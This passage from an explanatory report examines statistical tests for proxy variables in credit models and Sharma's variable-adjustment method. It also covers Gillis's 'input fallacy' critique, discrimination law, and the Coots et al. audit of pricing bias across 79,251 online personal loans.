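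Checking every combination of variables isn't practical. The 1,500 or more variables in Upstart's model make over 1.1 million pairs and over 560 million sets of three. Weerts and colleagues warn that with so many comparisons, some will look revealing by chance.

One suggested test is to train a model to predict the protected attribute from all the variables together, as Upstart's monitor did. The model should be the same type as the lender's, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns. The test can show that the data contain a complex proxy, but not which variables form it or whether the lending model uses them.

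A statistical test for proxies may find them almost everywhere. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) predicted borrowers' characteristics from the other variables in a set of Boston mortgage applications, most of them traditional. The AUC was 0.84 for whether a borrower was older than the local median and 0.90 for marital status.

Sharma acknowledges that the test misses complex proxies, and relies on disparate impact testing to limit their harm. That safeguard weakened when the federal government stopped treating disparate impact as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

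### Adjusting a variable instead of deleting it

If a lender deletes a flagged variable, it also loses any information the variable contained about repayment. Sharma gives the example of credit history, which is useful to a lender but can reveal age. Sometimes it is enough to cap the variable instead, as Upstart's monitor recommended for graduation year.

Sharma also proposes a more general method, which uses a second model called an adjuster. For each applicant, the adjuster calculates a correction from the other variables and adds it to the flagged variable. During training, the adjuster has data on who belongs to the group and learns corrections that reduce the highest concentration of group members in any range, with a penalty for large changes. The lending model then receives the adjusted variable and the other variables, but no data on group membership.

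On artificial data, the adjusters reduced the highest concentration by 35 to 72%, and every proxy then passed the test. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90% of the accuracy that deleting it would have lost. For weak predictors, the results ranged from 39 to 137%, too erratic to be very informative.

Sharma then used a 2018 survey of Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000. About 12% of people in the data belonged to the census category "some other race", compared with 29% of those without a high-school diploma. The test narrowly flagged education as a proxy with *B* at three, but education would have passed comfortably with *B* at 19.

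The table shows how the highest concentration of group members changed, and how much accuracy each version of the variable added compared with deleting the variable. The adjuster here is a neural network.

| Version of the education variable | Highest share of group members | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| With random noise added | 26% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, large penalty for changes | 24% | 0.0091 |
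| Adjusted, medium penalty | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, small penalty | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11% | 0 |

The medium adjustment kept about 77% of the gain and brought the concentration close to the group's overall share. Random noise removed most of the accuracy but little of the concentration.

A flexible enough lending model could learn to undo the adjustment, because it also receives the variables that the adjuster used to calculate it. For example, if an applicant's original value is 3 and the adjuster adds 2, the model receives 5 but could calculate the 2 from the other variables and subtract it. Together, the variables still contain all the original information, so the method may turn a simple proxy into a complex one, which the test can't detect. That might be part of the reason the model stays so accurate.

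Comparing the model's predictions for each group before and after adjustment would show whether this matters, but Sharma reports only the concentrations and the accuracy. A cap is safer where it works, because it actually discards information.

An adjusted variable is also hard to explain. The reason "your level of education, as corrected by a neural network" would not help many people who are refused a loan. It is also unsettled whether a lender may use group data to build the adjuster.

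### The input fallacy, and a reply

Gillis argues that regulators shouldn't rely on examining a model's inputs at all, and calls the belief that fair inputs make a model fair the "input fallacy". Gillis predicted risk from the Boston mortgage data, with simulated defaults, after removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The typical predicted risk still differed between white and non-white borrowers. The gap shrank, but partly because a model with fewer variables distinguishes less between borrowers of any kind.

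Removing an attribute can even widen a gap. In one of Gillis's examples, able people are less likely to default, and ability is equally common across racial groups. The lender can't observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. If colleges discriminate against minority applicants, not attending college is weaker evidence of low ability for those applicants. A model that includes race can account for this, but a model without race treats everyone who didn't attend college alike and overestimates the risk of minority borrowers.

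Gillis also criticises efforts to modify inputs, because their proponents often don't say what the changes should achieve. Sharma's adjuster, published four years later, does have a precise target. The main objection still applies, because a lender could meet that target for every variable and end up with a model that treats groups very differently.

Gillis would have a regulator apply the lender's pricing rule to a set of hypothetical borrowers and examine the prices each group would get.

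The best reply comes from the law on disparate treatment and its European counterpart, direct discrimination, where the question is why a person was treated worse. Weerts and colleagues discuss *James v Eastleigh*, a 1990 British case about a swimming pool that was free to people of state pension age. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay and women of the same age didn't. This was direct discrimination, even though the rule disadvantaged only a small subgroup of men. Sharma's test is meant to find this kind of local link, which an average can hide.

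Accuracy and good overall results don't excuse direct discrimination either. In 2011 the EU's highest court ruled that insurers could not base premiums on sex, although sex helps to predict claims. A comparison of approval rates would have shown no problem with the lender that refused everyone who had worked for one employer. A reviewer would have had to look at the variable itself to see whom the lender had singled out.

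*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* draws on US employment law to derive a test for input variables. As Gillis describes it, the test separates the part of a variable that predicts the outcome from the remainder, and bars the variable if the remainder correlates with a protected attribute. Gillis doubts that even ordinary credit variables would pass.

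The reply is weaker in the United States, where the new federal credit rule covers a proxy only if someone meant it to discriminate. Sharma's test can show that a variable works as a proxy, but it provides no evidence of intent. The legal argument is a good reason to examine inputs, but Gillis is right that a model whose inputs pass can still be unfair.

### What an audit of 79,251 loans found

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019, and found a problem that no test of individual variables could have revealed. The platform set prices automatically, and its model didn't use race or gender.

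One study compared how profitable loans to different groups were. A lender that judges risk accurately and sets prices to match should earn about the same return from every group. An unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender charged those borrowers too much for their risk.

| Borrowers | Annual return | Estimate of their risk in a reconstructed model |
|---|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About right |
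| Black | 7.7% | Too low |
| Men | 8.3% | About right |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high |

Black borrowers therefore paid less for their loans than their actual repayments justified, and women paid more. People who expect any bias to work against Black borrowers might not have looked for an error in their favor.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable. Differences in how people shopped for loans didn't seem to explain the gaps either, since the pattern was similar when they estimated what would have happened if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.

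The platform withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. Adding estimates of race and gender to that model corrected the errors for each group but raised AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. A reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

Using the corrected model would have been illegal disparate treatment. It would also have lowered approvals of Black applicants by about three percentage points and raised approvals of women by about 1.5.

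Sharma's test could have passed every variable in the original model without reducing either error, because the problem was missing information. Deleting proxies might have made the model overestimate women's risk even more, since a variable that reveals that a borrower is a woman can help the model predict her lower risk accurately.

The audit has limits. The platform inferred borrowers' race and gender from their names and other data, and the reconstructed model may differ from the real one. But some supporting evidence doesn't depend on the reconstruction. Among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Another limit is that the profit test covers only pricing. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random, charge the rest fair prices, and still pass the test.

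Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025), in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending*, want regulators to compare groups' approval rates and prices, and also to check how accurately a model predicts repayment for each group. Suppose a lender approves half of each of two groups, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. If its model identifies reliable borrowers well in one group and barely better than chance in the other, it will turn away many more people in the second group who would have repaid.

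### After the test

An audit like that of Coots and colleagues needs repayment records, which a lender doesn't have when someone proposes a new variable. Sharma's test can run before launch, but people have to choose which groups to test, how much evidence to require and how finely to divide the values. They also have to judge whether their data on group membership are good enough.

Someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged variable. If the test flags employment in private households as a proxy for sex, a reviewer could ask what the lender hopes to learn from it. If the lender wants to estimate income, a direct measure of income might make the variable unnecessary. If the lender can't find a substitute, someone has to weigh the accuracy lost by dropping the variable against the risk of discrimination from keeping it.

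A statistical test that flags a variable doesn't establish that using it is illegal. Weerts and colleagues cite an EU ruling that a person's country of birth can't by itself establish their ethnic origin, however strong the statistical link. A US lender might reach the opposite conclusion about the same variable, because US credit law covers national origin.

Variables that pass also need some thought, because a reviewer may guess which combinations are worth testing. For example, a reviewer who wonders what kind of 45-year-old has only three years of credit history can combine age with length of credit history and test the result.

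A language model might be able to suggest such combinations. Chen and colleagues' automated auditor is only indirect evidence of this, because it reviewed whole decision rules and already had a measurement of their bias.

Sharma suggests a different kind of screening for lenders that use a language model to read applicants' writing. A classifier would estimate whether the text reveals group membership, for example through dialect. If so, software would rewrite the text in standard English before the language model read it. Sharma hasn't tested the idea, and notes that researchers haven't extensively checked whether such rewriting preserves meaning.
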